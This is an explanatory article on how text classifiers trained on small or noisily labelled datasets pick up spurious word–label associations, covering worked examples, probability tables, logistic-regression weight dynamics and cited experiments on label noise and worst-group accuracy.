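# Spurious word–label associations in text classifiers trained on small, noisy datasets

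## What a spurious link between a word and a label is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers build one by collecting example texts, labeling each, and running a learning procedure that adjusts the program until its output matches those labels. The procedure is not given the reasons for the labels, so it picks up whatever regularities separate the texts under one label from those under another, including some that have nothing to do with what the label means.

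Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, give a simplified example. Three positive review snippets describe performances as "excellent", "strong and exquisite" and "stunning", and one negative snippet calls a movie horrible. A classifier trained on these four snippets labels the phrase "lackluster performances" positive. The mistake is fairly reasonable given the data, because each word of praise occurs only once, while "performances" occurs in all three positive snippets and never in the negative one. It therefore predicts the label better than any word that expresses an opinion.

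Real classifiers make the same kind of error. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a product-review classifier that correctly labelled a complaint about a container that let bread go stale as negative. Changing one occurrence of "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction to positive.

A token is one of the units a program cuts a text into, usually a word or a piece of a word. The classifier learns from a collection of labelled texts called the training set, and developers check it on a separate collection called the test set. A spurious word, such as "performances", predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. A genuine word is one whose meaning is a reason for the label, such as "excellent". A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and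 fails where the correlation between that feature and the label is absent or reversed.

People can mostly agree on which words are genuinely linked to a label and which are spuriously linked. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in choosing the label. Two annotators who applied this test to words from film reviews, book reviews and toxic comments agreed about 96% of the time, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

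Training data can also contain wrong labels, which are called label noise. Random noise affects every text with the same probability, as when a tired annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. Feature-dependent noise depends on the content of the text. If a keyword rule marks every comment containing "kill" as toxic, then "this workout will kill me" gets a wrong label because of that word. Wang and Culotta split book reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the rating of its review. They then checked 500 sentences by hand and found 484 labelled correctly. The other 16 are probably closer to feature-dependent noise, since this procedure mislabels sentences that differ in sentiment from their review, such as a positive sentence in a negative review.

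### How three kinds of classifier turn a text into a label

The simplest kind of classifier is the bag-of-words linear model, which counts words and ignores their order. It learns a weight for each word in its vocabulary from the labelled dataset. To classify a text, the model multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts "positive" if the total is high enough. In the example, "lackluster" never occurs in the four training snippets, so it has no learned weight, and the positive weight on "performances" alone determines the prediction. When Wang and Culotta fitted a model of this type to about 10,700 sentences from film reviews, "spielberg" received a large positive weight. The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal received a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

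A recurrent model processes the words of a text in order. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). It turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding and uses it to update a running memory, with learned gates controlling how much of the old memory to keep. After the last word, a final layer turns the memory into a label. The memory depends on word order, so an LSTM can in principle treat "not good" differently from "good". In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) experimented on artificial sequences with a typical small LSTM model, which had an embedding layer, a single LSTM layer, and a small network on top. A model with no earlier training must learn all of these parts, including the embedding of every word, from the labelled dataset. Developers sometimes load ready-made word embeddings instead, so that only the other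 parts start untrained.

BERT and related models such as RoBERTa are pretrained encoders. They are transformers, networks that repeatedly update each token's list of numbers with information from the other tokens, and they have already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. To classify a text, a BERT model feeds the final numbers for a special marker at the start of the text into a new classification layer, which is trained from scratch on the small dataset. Standard fine-tuning also adjusts every parameter of the encoder, though developers can freeze the encoder and train only the new layer. A pretrained encoder probably has some useful representation of "lackluster" before it is trained on any labelled reviews, but this does not rule out the error, since the classifier that went wrong on "bread" was a BERT model.

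### Why test accuracy hides the error

Developers normally split one collection of labelled texts at random into a training set and a test set. A classifier that has merely memorised its training examples does poorly on the test set, because memorised details don't help with new texts. But if "performances" mostly accompanies praise in the training set, it does in the test set too, so a classifier that relies on this shortcut still scores well.

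In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Test pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this, because location and shape both give the right answer on all of them.

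*Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022), a set of lecture slides, shows the same ambiguity in text. Suppose that every positive training review ends in an exclamation mark and no negative one does. The rule "predict positive if the text ends with an exclamation mark" then fits the data exactly as well as "predict positive if the text recommends the film". Telling the two rules apart requires a review like "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", and a test set drawn from the same source may not contain one.

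A classifier that relies on a spurious link can still score well on test data that contains the same link. Chew and colleagues filtered a sample of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. The classifier was right on 95.7% of test reviews filtered in the same way, but on only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews containing at least one of the two words, barely better than chance. The same encoder trained on unfiltered reviews reached 95.6% on those unfiltered test reviews, so they were not especially hard to classify.

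This is an extreme case, since the filter made the correlation perfect. Natural correlations have some exceptions. In SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, "Spielberg" appears with the positive label about 92% of the time. An ordinary test set will therefore contain a few minority examples, which are texts where the spurious word appears with its less common label. But a classifier can get all of them wrong and lose very little overall accuracy.

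The average score can make a classifier look worse after spurious words are removed, even when it does better on minority examples. Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from their film-review classifier step by step and scored it separately on minority examples and on texts where the spurious word pointed to the right label. Performance rose by up to 20% on the minority examples and fell by about as much on the other group. The combined score fell because the other group was larger.

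### Irrelevant words and insufficient words

The word "not" is a harder case than "performances" or "bread", which clearly should not decide whether a review is favourable. In natural language inference, a program judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "Not" appears with the contradiction label so often that a model can rely on it alone. Researchers have long listed this among the standard spurious correlations, even though nobody can do the task while ignoring "not".

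Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases with two probabilities. For a text that contains the word and has the label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another fitting one changes the label. For a text that has neither, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word produces the label. Both are roughly zero for the film title "Titanic" and a positive review, so the word is irrelevant. They are not exactly zero because context can always make a word matter, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title does convey the verdict. For "not" and contradiction, necessity is often high and sufficiency low, so the word matters but does not determine the label by itself.

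A good classifier's prediction should not change when an irrelevant word is replaced, such as "Titanic" with another title, but it often should when an insufficient word is replaced, such as "not" with "also". A test that treats every changed prediction as a fault will therefore count correct responses to replacing "not" as errors.

The two kinds also respond differently to balancing the labels, the obvious remedy. Joshi and colleagues made every label equally common among examples with an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added, and among examples with an insufficient one, heavy word overlap between the two sentences being compared. A RoBERTa model trained only on sentences with the exclamation marks did about as well on sentences without them. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label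 in its training data. This is probably because high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different skills. Learning to recognise that "the whole week" means "the entire week" does little to help a model infer that someone in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

### Should any single word carry information about a label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define spurious links much more strictly. They argue that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically or metaphorically, and judges the review by how its words combine. So in a dataset that tests understanding, the texts containing any given word should be spread evenly over the labels, half and half if there are two.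 They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

Real datasets miss that standard, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Imagine someone collecting reviews from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" comes up, the collector discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" then becomes 1/(2 − *r*). That is one half if the collector never discards anything, two thirds if *r* is one half, and close to one if nearly every such review goes in the bin. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves this share where it is. (In a small dataset, chance alone can also tilt the balance.)

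Joshi and colleagues reject the conclusion for words like "not". They argue that if the label really depends on a word, the prediction should too, and that the mistake is to ignore the other words that matter, for example by calling every review with "not" negative. The two papers agree about irrelevant words, and neither wants "not" alone to determine a label. Their positions are closer still because Joshi and colleagues define a word as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and admit that on a strict reading this may make every word spurious, since context can modify them all. They still disagree because Gardner and colleagues think a word considered alone should give a model no information about the label, while Joshi and colleagues think it often must. Their remedy for an insufficient word is more examples of the rare combinations it appears in, such as double negation.

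Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words does not achieve its purpose. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the single words are perfectly balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs as well moves the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They also doubt that the goal is desirable, since people rely on sensible defaults when context is missing, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is pleased.

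The strict standard is too demanding for anyone who just wants a classifier that works, and Gardner and colleagues more or less accept this. They write that exploiting the word "amazing" is useful for labelling film reviews accurately, and a distraction only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. The same defence doesn't apply to "performances", which is spurious on the strict view and irrelevant in Joshi and colleagues' terms.

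Counting words cannot separate "performances" from "amazing", since both can correlate with a positive label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers who write it happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. But it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. The sentence stays positive when "pizza" is changed to "movie", but becomes negative when "amazing" is changed to "greasy".

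Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. If negation is equally common in praise and complaint, and exactly half of all sentences contain it, then neither "not" nor "delicious" alone predicts the label, although changing either one can flip it. Real datasets are almost never balanced this perfectly, so nearly every word in them correlates with the label to some degree. A statistical test can find the words with the strongest correlations, but someone who knows what the label means has to decide which are spurious.

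## How a small dataset makes unrelated words predict the label

A word unrelated to the label can correlate with it by chance. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and an unrelated word occurs in *k* of its texts. The labels of those texts behave like *k* coin flips, so they are all positive with probability 0.5^*k* and all negative with the same probability. The word therefore appears under only one label with probability 2 × 0.5^*k*, which is 1 in 16 for a word in five texts. Among 1,000 unrelated words that each occur in five texts, about 62 will look like perfect predictors.

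| Texts containing the word | Chance that all have the same label | Expected number among 1,000 such words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 250 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 62 |
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.06 |

Each additional text that an unrelated word appears in halves the chance that all its texts share one label, so almost all words that predict the label perfectly by accident are rare. Words that predict it imperfectly by accident can be slightly more common. Of 1,000 unrelated words that each occur in ten texts, only about 2 will have all ten under one label, but about 21 will have at least nine, and a word that predicts the label correctly nine times in ten is still very useful to a classifier.

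When one label is much rarer than the other, accidental signals for the rare label come from very rare words. If 10% of comments are toxic, an unrelated word that appears in five comments has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing only in toxic ones. The chance is 1 in 100 for a word in two comments and 1 in 10 for a word in a single comment. The word in five comments has a 59% chance of appearing only in harmless ones, but this adds little information because most comments are harmless anyway.

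### Why most words in a small dataset are rare

In most collections of text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. Linguists call this Zipf's law. If it held exactly, half of all distinct words would occur once, a sixth would occur twice, and in general a share of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) would occur exactly *n* times.

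A dataset with 6,000 distinct words would then have about 3,000 that occur once, 1,000 that occur twice and 200 that occur five times. If none of the words were related to the label and each occurrence of a word were in a different text, about 680 of the words that occur at least twice would still appear under only one label. About 20 of those would occur five or more times.

Each of the 3,000 words that occur once perfectly predicts the label of the only example it appears in. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict ranking by pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly a word goes with a label, would return words that appear only once in the dataset. Researchers who use the measure to look for suspicious words therefore set a minimum number of occurrences, more or less arbitrarily.

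Larger datasets still contain many rare words. Vocabulary grows very roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so a dataset four times as large has about twice as many distinct words, and many of the new ones are rare. But a word that was rare in the smaller dataset usually occurs more often in the larger one. For example, an unrelated word that occurs in 1% of texts appears about five times in a dataset of 500 texts, which gives it a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect accidental link. In a dataset of 5,000 texts, it appears about 50 times, and the chance is less than one in 500 trillion. In both cases, the word will appear in 1% of the texts that the classifier sees later. Small datasets are a problem because they create accidental links for words common enough to affect later predictions.

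### Links that come from how the texts were collected

More data removes only the links that are due to chance. Chance deviations are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews containing the word. For an unrelated word, the share of those reviews that are positive typically differs from one half by about 22 percentage points if the word is in 5 reviews, and by about 2 points if it is in 500. But if a collector keeps discarding negative reviews that contain a word, as in the model that Gardner and colleagues use, the word stays linked to the positive label however many reviews are collected.

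Abusive language datasets are especially prone to this problem because random sampling finds so little abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. To collect a few thousand abusive examples, dataset builders usually search for topics or keywords that tend to attract abuse, and those topics become associated with the label.

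Waseem and Hovy built a widely used Twitter dataset in this way. Many of its tweets are about women in sports, especially whether women should commentate on football, and these tweets are often sexist. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by their association with abuse, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In their ranking for another Twitter dataset, which was sampled almost at random, the top ten were all swear words, slurs or insults. Both datasets come from the same site, so the difference is probably due to the sampling.

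The researchers then trained a simple word-based classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read them and judged that at most 5% were.

The search terms can also become predictors. In this dataset the query "WomenAgainstFeminism" goes with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. When Wiegand and colleagues removed the 17 query words and retrained the classifier, its F1 score fell from 80.5 to 76.3. For each label, F1 combines the share of texts given that label that deserve it with the share of texts deserving it that receive it. The scores here are averages over the two labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing 25 topic words they judged irrelevant to abuse, such as "football", lowered the score to 74.7. These 25 came from the 100 most strongly associated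 words, so there are probably more further down the list.

Authorship can also be confounded with the label. A single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier may do well on such data by learning these few people's topics and phrasing, even without seeing the account names.

The harmless texts can be just as unrepresentative. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that the harmless examples in Wikipedia Detox, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, lean towards topics specific to that platform. A classifier trained on them could learn that talk about Wikipedia is harmless, which would not help it classify texts from elsewhere.

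When a word is linked to a label by chance, the link holds only in the training set, so a classifier that relies on it will lose accuracy on an ordinary test set. A link created by how the texts were collected usually holds in the test set too, so detecting it requires testing on texts from elsewhere. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5 on held-out tweets from that dataset, but between 53 and 62 on five other abuse datasets. Part of that drop must come from differences in what each dataset counts as abuse and where its texts come from. But a change of source doesn't always lower scores that much. Two of the more randomly sampled datasets came from Wikipedia and Twitter, and classifiers trained on either one scored about 85 on the other.

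### Predicting labels from stop words alone

A person reading a list of words associated with abuse would easily spot "football", but would probably miss links spread thinly over many ordinary words. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) tested how well a classifier can do with only stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the" that mostly serve grammar.

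They took six two-label tasks and balanced the labels, so that guessing would be right half the time. They kept only the stop words in each text, shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. For comparison, they built a much simpler classifier that counts how often each stop word occurs under each label in the training set and picks the label whose counts fit the new text better. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each method classified correctly.

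| Task | Training texts | BERT, full text | Stop-word counts | BERT, shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 20,000 | 94.2 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 8,530 | 85.2 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| SST film reviews | 6,920 | 92.4 | 62.4 | 60.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 448,000 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| Tweets, positive or negative emotion | 16,000 | 98.4 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 9,426 | 66.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 |

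Every figure is above 50%. On BoolQ, BERT did almost as well with shuffled stop words as with the full question and passage. Chance links between words and labels can't explain these results, both because such links would not carry over to test texts and because the largest dataset has the highest stop-word score.

Liusie and colleagues say that shuffled stop words should have no causal relationship with the label. This is a bit too strong, because their list, taken from the standard programming toolkit NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "very". A review that uses "not" often may well be more negative, so the word is relevant to the label even though it is insufficient to determine it. Some of the accuracy in the last column could come from such words.

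A classifier can learn to use stop words even when it is trained on the full text. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews, along with a transformer of the same design that had no pretraining. Given only the shuffled stop words of new IMDB reviews, BERT was right 57.7% of the time and the other model 60.0%, both above chance. On the stop words of tweets, both were at chance.

The researchers also tested both models on complete texts from other datasets. BERT fell from 94.2% on IMDB to 71.2% on tweets, and the model without pretraining fell from 88.2% to 59.1%. To see whether stop words were misleading the models, the researchers ranked the tweets by how closely their stop words resembled those of positive IMDB reviews. The ranking no longer predicted the true labels, but the predictions of the model without pretraining still followed it, while BERT's followed it only weakly.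 The pattern was similar when they trained on Yelp reviews and tested on SST. These results are decent evidence that stop words influenced the predictions on unfamiliar texts. They don't establish how much of the 29-point drop stop words caused, since a model trained only on film reviews could do badly on tweets for many other reasons.

### How training picks up a rare word

A link between a word and a label in the data affects the classifier only if training turns it into a weight. This is easiest to follow in logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a bag-of-words linear model. The classifier converts the total *z* of a text's word weights into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) that the label is positive. Training starts with all weights at zero and changes them in small steps. Under the rule in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, each text that contains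 a word once changes that word's weight by *y* − *p* times a small constant called the learning rate, where *y* is 1 if the text is positive and 0 if it is negative.

With all weights at zero, *p* is one half for every text. Each positive text pushes the weights of its words up by 0.5, and each negative text pushes them down by the same amount. The total push on a word is therefore half the difference between the numbers of positive and negative texts that contain it. Wang and Culotta count "enjoyable" as a genuine word in film reviews. Suppose it occurs in 24 positive reviews and 6 negative ones, while "harbour" occurs in 5 positive reviews and no negative ones. The push is 9 on "enjoyable" and 2.5 on "harbour", so the classifier learns the genuine word first, even though "harbour" predicts the label more reliably in this dataset.

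This doesn't last, because as the weight of "enjoyable" grows, *p* gets closer to the label of the 24 positive reviews and further from that of the 6 negative ones. The positive reviews then raise the weight less at each step, and the negative ones lower it more. The two effects cancel when *p* reaches 0.8, the share of positive reviews among those with the word, and the weight settles at about 1.39. "Harbour" appears in no negative reviews, so its weight keeps rising. The table shows both weights during training with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming that no review contains both words and ignoring the other words in the reviews.

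| Training steps | Weight of "enjoyable" (24 positive, 6 negative) | Weight of "harbour" (5 positive, 0 negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 3.87 |

By the ninth step, the unrelated word counts for more than the genuine one. If training continued unchecked, its weight would grow forever. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) explain in the textbook *Regression and Other Stories* that when a predictor, or any weighted combination of predictors, lines up perfectly with the outcome, which statisticians call separation, the best estimate of at least one weight is infinite. In practice, developers stop training or penalise large weights, so how much "harbour" counts in the final model depends partly on those choices.

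Real reviews contain many words at once, so rare words gain the most from reviews that the genuine words don't already classify correctly, and little from the rest. If all five "harbour" reviews also contained "enjoyable", *p* would already be 0.8 for them once "enjoyable" had settled, and the push on "harbour" would be 5 × 0.2 = 1 instead of 2.5.

A rare word's weight changes much more when the classifier gets a text containing it wrong. For example, a negative review might read "Nothing about this lighthouse drama is enjoyable." If the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8 of being positive, the review pushes the weight of each of its words down with a strength of 0.8. That is four times as strong as the upward push from a positive review containing "enjoyable" that also gets a probability of 0.8. Words like "this" and "about" also occur in many positive reviews, which push their weights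 back up. "Nothing" would be a sensible word to adjust, but other reviews affect its weight too. If "lighthouse" occurs nowhere else, no other review opposes the change, and its weight falls until the review is classified correctly. The classifier will then give the next review that mentions a lighthouse a lower probability of being positive.

A small dataset has enough rare words for a classifier to fit nearly every text in this way. With 500 reviews and 3,000 words that occur only once, the average review contains six words found in no other review. Weights on those words alone could reproduce any set of labels, including random ones, so a classifier can fit mislabelled texts too.

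### Spurious words as noise shared by several texts

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, prove a similar result for a small neural network, in a setting closer to images than to text. Each training example consists of patches. One patch contains a genuine feature that reveals the label, and another contains strong random noise that is different in every example. Some genuine features are common and others are rare, and each example has just one. If the examples were film reviews, the genuine features would be different ways of expressing an opinion, and the noise would be the words peculiar to each review.

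The network can classify a training example correctly by learning its genuine feature or by memorising its noise, and it does whichever is faster. It learns a feature faster when more examples share it, while the speed of memorising depends on the strength of the noise. Roughly, the network learns a feature in time only if the number of training examples containing it is well above σ^*q*, where σ is the noise strength and *q* is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. It memorises examples whose features are too rare. Shen and colleagues prove that the network can reach perfect training accuracy without learning any of the rare features, and that it then misclassifies about half of the new examples with those features. In one of their settings, the common feature covers half of all examples, so the error rate on new examples is about a quarter.

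In this account, a spurious feature is noise that appears in more than one example. The network memorises ordinary noise one example at a time, but a spurious feature gets a push from every example that contains it. Early in training, the net push is proportional to the difference between how often the feature occurs under one label and how often it occurs under the other, which is the quantity that gave 2.5 for "harbour". If this difference is large enough compared with the remaining noise, the network can come to rely on the feature, even if the feature is weaker than the noise in any single example.

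In logistic regression, the first update to a weight doesn't depend on the weight's size, but in this network the updates grow as a feature is learned, so a feature that gets ahead early is then learned faster. Shen and colleagues show that the network can memorise noise in cases where a linear model would still learn the genuine features. The logistic regression example may therefore understate the problem for neural networks.

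The proofs assume a two-layer network with an unusual activation function and data with far more dimensions than examples. The result describes the moment when the network first fits all the training data. Shen and colleagues sketch the argument for spurious features but do not prove it formally. None of this covers a pretrained encoder, which starts with useful features.

Experiments on images give the account some support. In one test, *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* added a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat pictures and the lower half of some dog pictures. Shifting the row up or down by at most two pixels on each pass through the data improved accuracy on clean pictures. The row still revealed the label, since it never left its half, but it had become harder to learn. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested much rarer patterns,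 adding a small pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of a single class. It concludes that networks learn spurious correlations that occur in only a few examples.

Shen and colleagues also took artificial data in which every feature was equally frequent and added more examples of one genuine feature, making it the most common. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell, even though every added example was correctly labelled and contained that genuine feature. By analogy, a few hundred more reviews that call a film "enjoyable" would probably do little to help a classifier that uses words like "lighthouse" to fit the less obvious reviews.

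## How wrong labels increase reliance on unrelated words

When two labels are equally common, random noise weakens the link between relevant words and their labels but does not create extra accidental links. A text containing an unrelated word is equally likely to have either label, with or without noise. But if one label in five is wrong, the share of positive labels among the reviews containing "enjoyable" in the earlier example falls on average from 80% to 68%.

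Random noise also makes it harder for training to correct a spurious link that is already strong. Qiao and Low (2024) analysed this case in *Understanding Domain Generalization* by counting the exceptions to each rule.

### Counting exceptions

Suppose a training set has 200 reviews, each mentioning either a book or a movie. In 180 of them, "book" goes with praise and "movie" with complaint. The other 20 are minority examples, such as a favourable review of a movie. A classifier could follow the genuine rule, based on the opinion expressed, or the spurious rule, based only on whether the review contains "book" or "movie". If every label is correct, the genuine rule fits all 200 reviews and the spurious rule fails on 20. To fit every training label, a classifier that follows the spurious rule must also memorise those 20, for example through words that occur in no other review.

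Now suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong at random, which on average means 36 of the 180 reviews and 4 of the 20 minority examples. The genuine rule conflicts with all 40 wrong labels. The spurious rule conflicts with the same 36, and also with the 16 minority examples that still have the right label, for a total of 52. It fits the other 4 by accident, because it predicts the wrong label for every minority example. The genuine rule's advantage has therefore fallen from 20 to 12.

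Let *n* be the number of examples, γ the share of them in which the spurious feature agrees with the true label, and η the noise rate. On average, the genuine rule has *n*η exceptions and the spurious rule has *n*[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]. The difference is *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). The table shows the counts for 200 examples and γ = 0.9.

| Wrong labels | Exceptions to the genuine rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Advantage of the genuine rule |
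|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 20% | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| 30% | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The genuine and spurious rules are right and wrong on the same 180 ordinary reviews, so only the 20 minority examples can distinguish them. For each wrong label among those 20, the genuine rule matches one fewer label and the spurious rule matches one more, so the genuine rule's advantage shrinks by two examples.

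These are averages, and a small dataset can be much worse by chance. If there are only three minority examples and 20% of labels are wrong, there is about a 10% chance that at least two are mislabelled. The spurious rule then fits the training data better than the correct one.

### Why the rule with more exceptions can still win

By this count, the genuine rule has fewer exceptions at any noise rate below one half. A classifier can still learn the spurious rule, because the number of exceptions only partly determines which rule it learns. Qiao and Low compare the total size of the weights that each rule needs.

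They study a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. Some features are genuine, some are spurious, and a very large number are random details unrelated to the task. They mainly assume that the genuine features alone would classify every example correctly if no label were wrong, that the noise is random, and that the genuine rule needs weights at least as large as those of the spurious rule. The last assumption is plausible for text because people express praise in many ways, so a classifier needs weights on many opinion words, while the spurious rule in the example needs them only on "book" and "movie".

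With so many features, many different sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, favors some of these sets over others. In logistic regression, the weights keep growing after they fit every example, but their ratios approach those of the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Training is therefore more likely to produce a classifier that can reach these scores with smaller weights.

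Memorising an example adds to this sum. The random details of two examples barely overlap, so the weights that memorise one do almost nothing for the other, and each memorised example adds roughly the same amount, *C*. If *G* is the size of the weights on the genuine features and *S* the size of those on the spurious features, the totals are roughly:

- genuine rule: *G* + *n*η*C*
- spurious rule: *S* + *n*[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]*C*

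Subtracting one from the other gives the main theorem. With high probability, the spurious rule has the smaller weights if

*G* − *S* ≥ *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)*C*.

The right-hand side is the genuine rule's advantage from the table, multiplied by the penalty *C* for memorising one example. Suppose the genuine features need weights 15*C* larger than the spurious ones. Without noise, the genuine rule reduces the penalty for exceptions by 20*C*, so its total penalty is 5*C* lower. With 20% noise, the reduction is only 12*C*, so the spurious rule's total is 3*C* lower. The spurious rule has the lower total at any noise rate above 12.5%.

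More data of the same kind reverses this. With 400 reviews and 20% noise, the genuine rule reduces the training loss by 24*C*, enough to give it the lower training objective again. A developer needs 1/(1 − 2η) times as many examples to restore the advantage the rule would have on a clean dataset, which is a quarter more at 10% noise, two thirds more at 20%, and five times as many at 40%. Qiao and Low also prove that with unlimited data, ordinary training can still reach the most accurate classifier at any noise rate below one half. So the harm from random noise in this model comes from having too few examples.

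The theorem compares only two extreme classifiers, one using only genuine features and the other only spurious ones. Qiao and Low point out that a classifier using the spurious features and some of the genuine ones would have smaller weights than the purely spurious one. The theorem therefore shows that training will not produce the purely genuine classifier, but it doesn't establish how heavily the trained classifier will rely on spurious features. The derivation also treats *C* as a constant and leaves out any effect of noise on *G* and *S*.

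In their simulation, they trained logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples with five genuine features, five spurious ones and 3,000 random ones. The spurious features agreed with the label in 99% of examples, leaving ten minority examples in which they didn't. Without label noise, the classifier made almost no mistakes on new minority examples. As the noise increased, its error rose much more on minority examples than on the rest, and its decision boundary depended more on the spurious features. Adding training examples lowered the error on both groups.

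### Results on real images and comments

The clearest experimental support comes from a partly artificial task in which a small neural network, trained from scratch, sorts handwritten digits into two classes. Qiao and Low coloured the digits so that colour matched the class in about 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 97.1% with clean labels, 77.8% with 10% label noise and 39.5% with 25% label noise. The last figure is well below chance, so the network must have been using colour. By then it had also memorised about three quarters of the wrong labels.

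The results on natural images look similar at first. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Researchers score classifiers on it by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. A pretrained image network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% when 10% of the training labels were wrong.

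However, average accuracy fell just as much. The table includes Waterbirds+, a second version of the dataset, and CelebA+, a similar dataset in which the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people are men.

| Dataset | Worst group, clean labels | Worst group, 10% noise | Average, clean labels | Average, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 61.4 | 91.9 | 63.6 |
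| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 64.6 | 90.3 | 73.5 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 65.4 | 91.9 | 76.2 |

Another reason to doubt that the Waterbirds drop reflects growing reliance on the background is that each training step in that version drew equally many pictures from all four combinations of bird and background, so the background no longer predicted the bird. Waterbirds+ keeps most of the correlation, and there noise lowered the worst-group and average scores by about 17 points each, so it didn't hurt the classifiers more on minority examples.

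Qiao and Low ran the same comparison on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They grouped the comments by label and by whether they mention Black people. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with clean labels, 67.9% with 10% noise and 55.4% with 25% noise. In the version that keeps more of the original correlation, it was 69.2%, 59.8% and 52.5%. The correlation therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 21 points without noise, 8 points with 10% noise and 3 points with 25%. If noise had made the correlation more harmful, this gap should have grown. There was room for it to grow at 10% noise, but little at 25%, where both scores were close to chance.

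On the coloured digits, methods meant to discourage spurious features, such as invariant risk minimisation, memorised fewer wrong labels and were far more accurate than ordinary training under heavy noise. On the real datasets, none of these methods was clearly better. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining and short training runs leave less time for memorisation, and that spurious features in real data may not be easier to learn than genuine ones. For instance, a person's gender may be harder to recognise in a picture than blond hair. They conjecture that the failure their theorem describes is less pronounced in practice.

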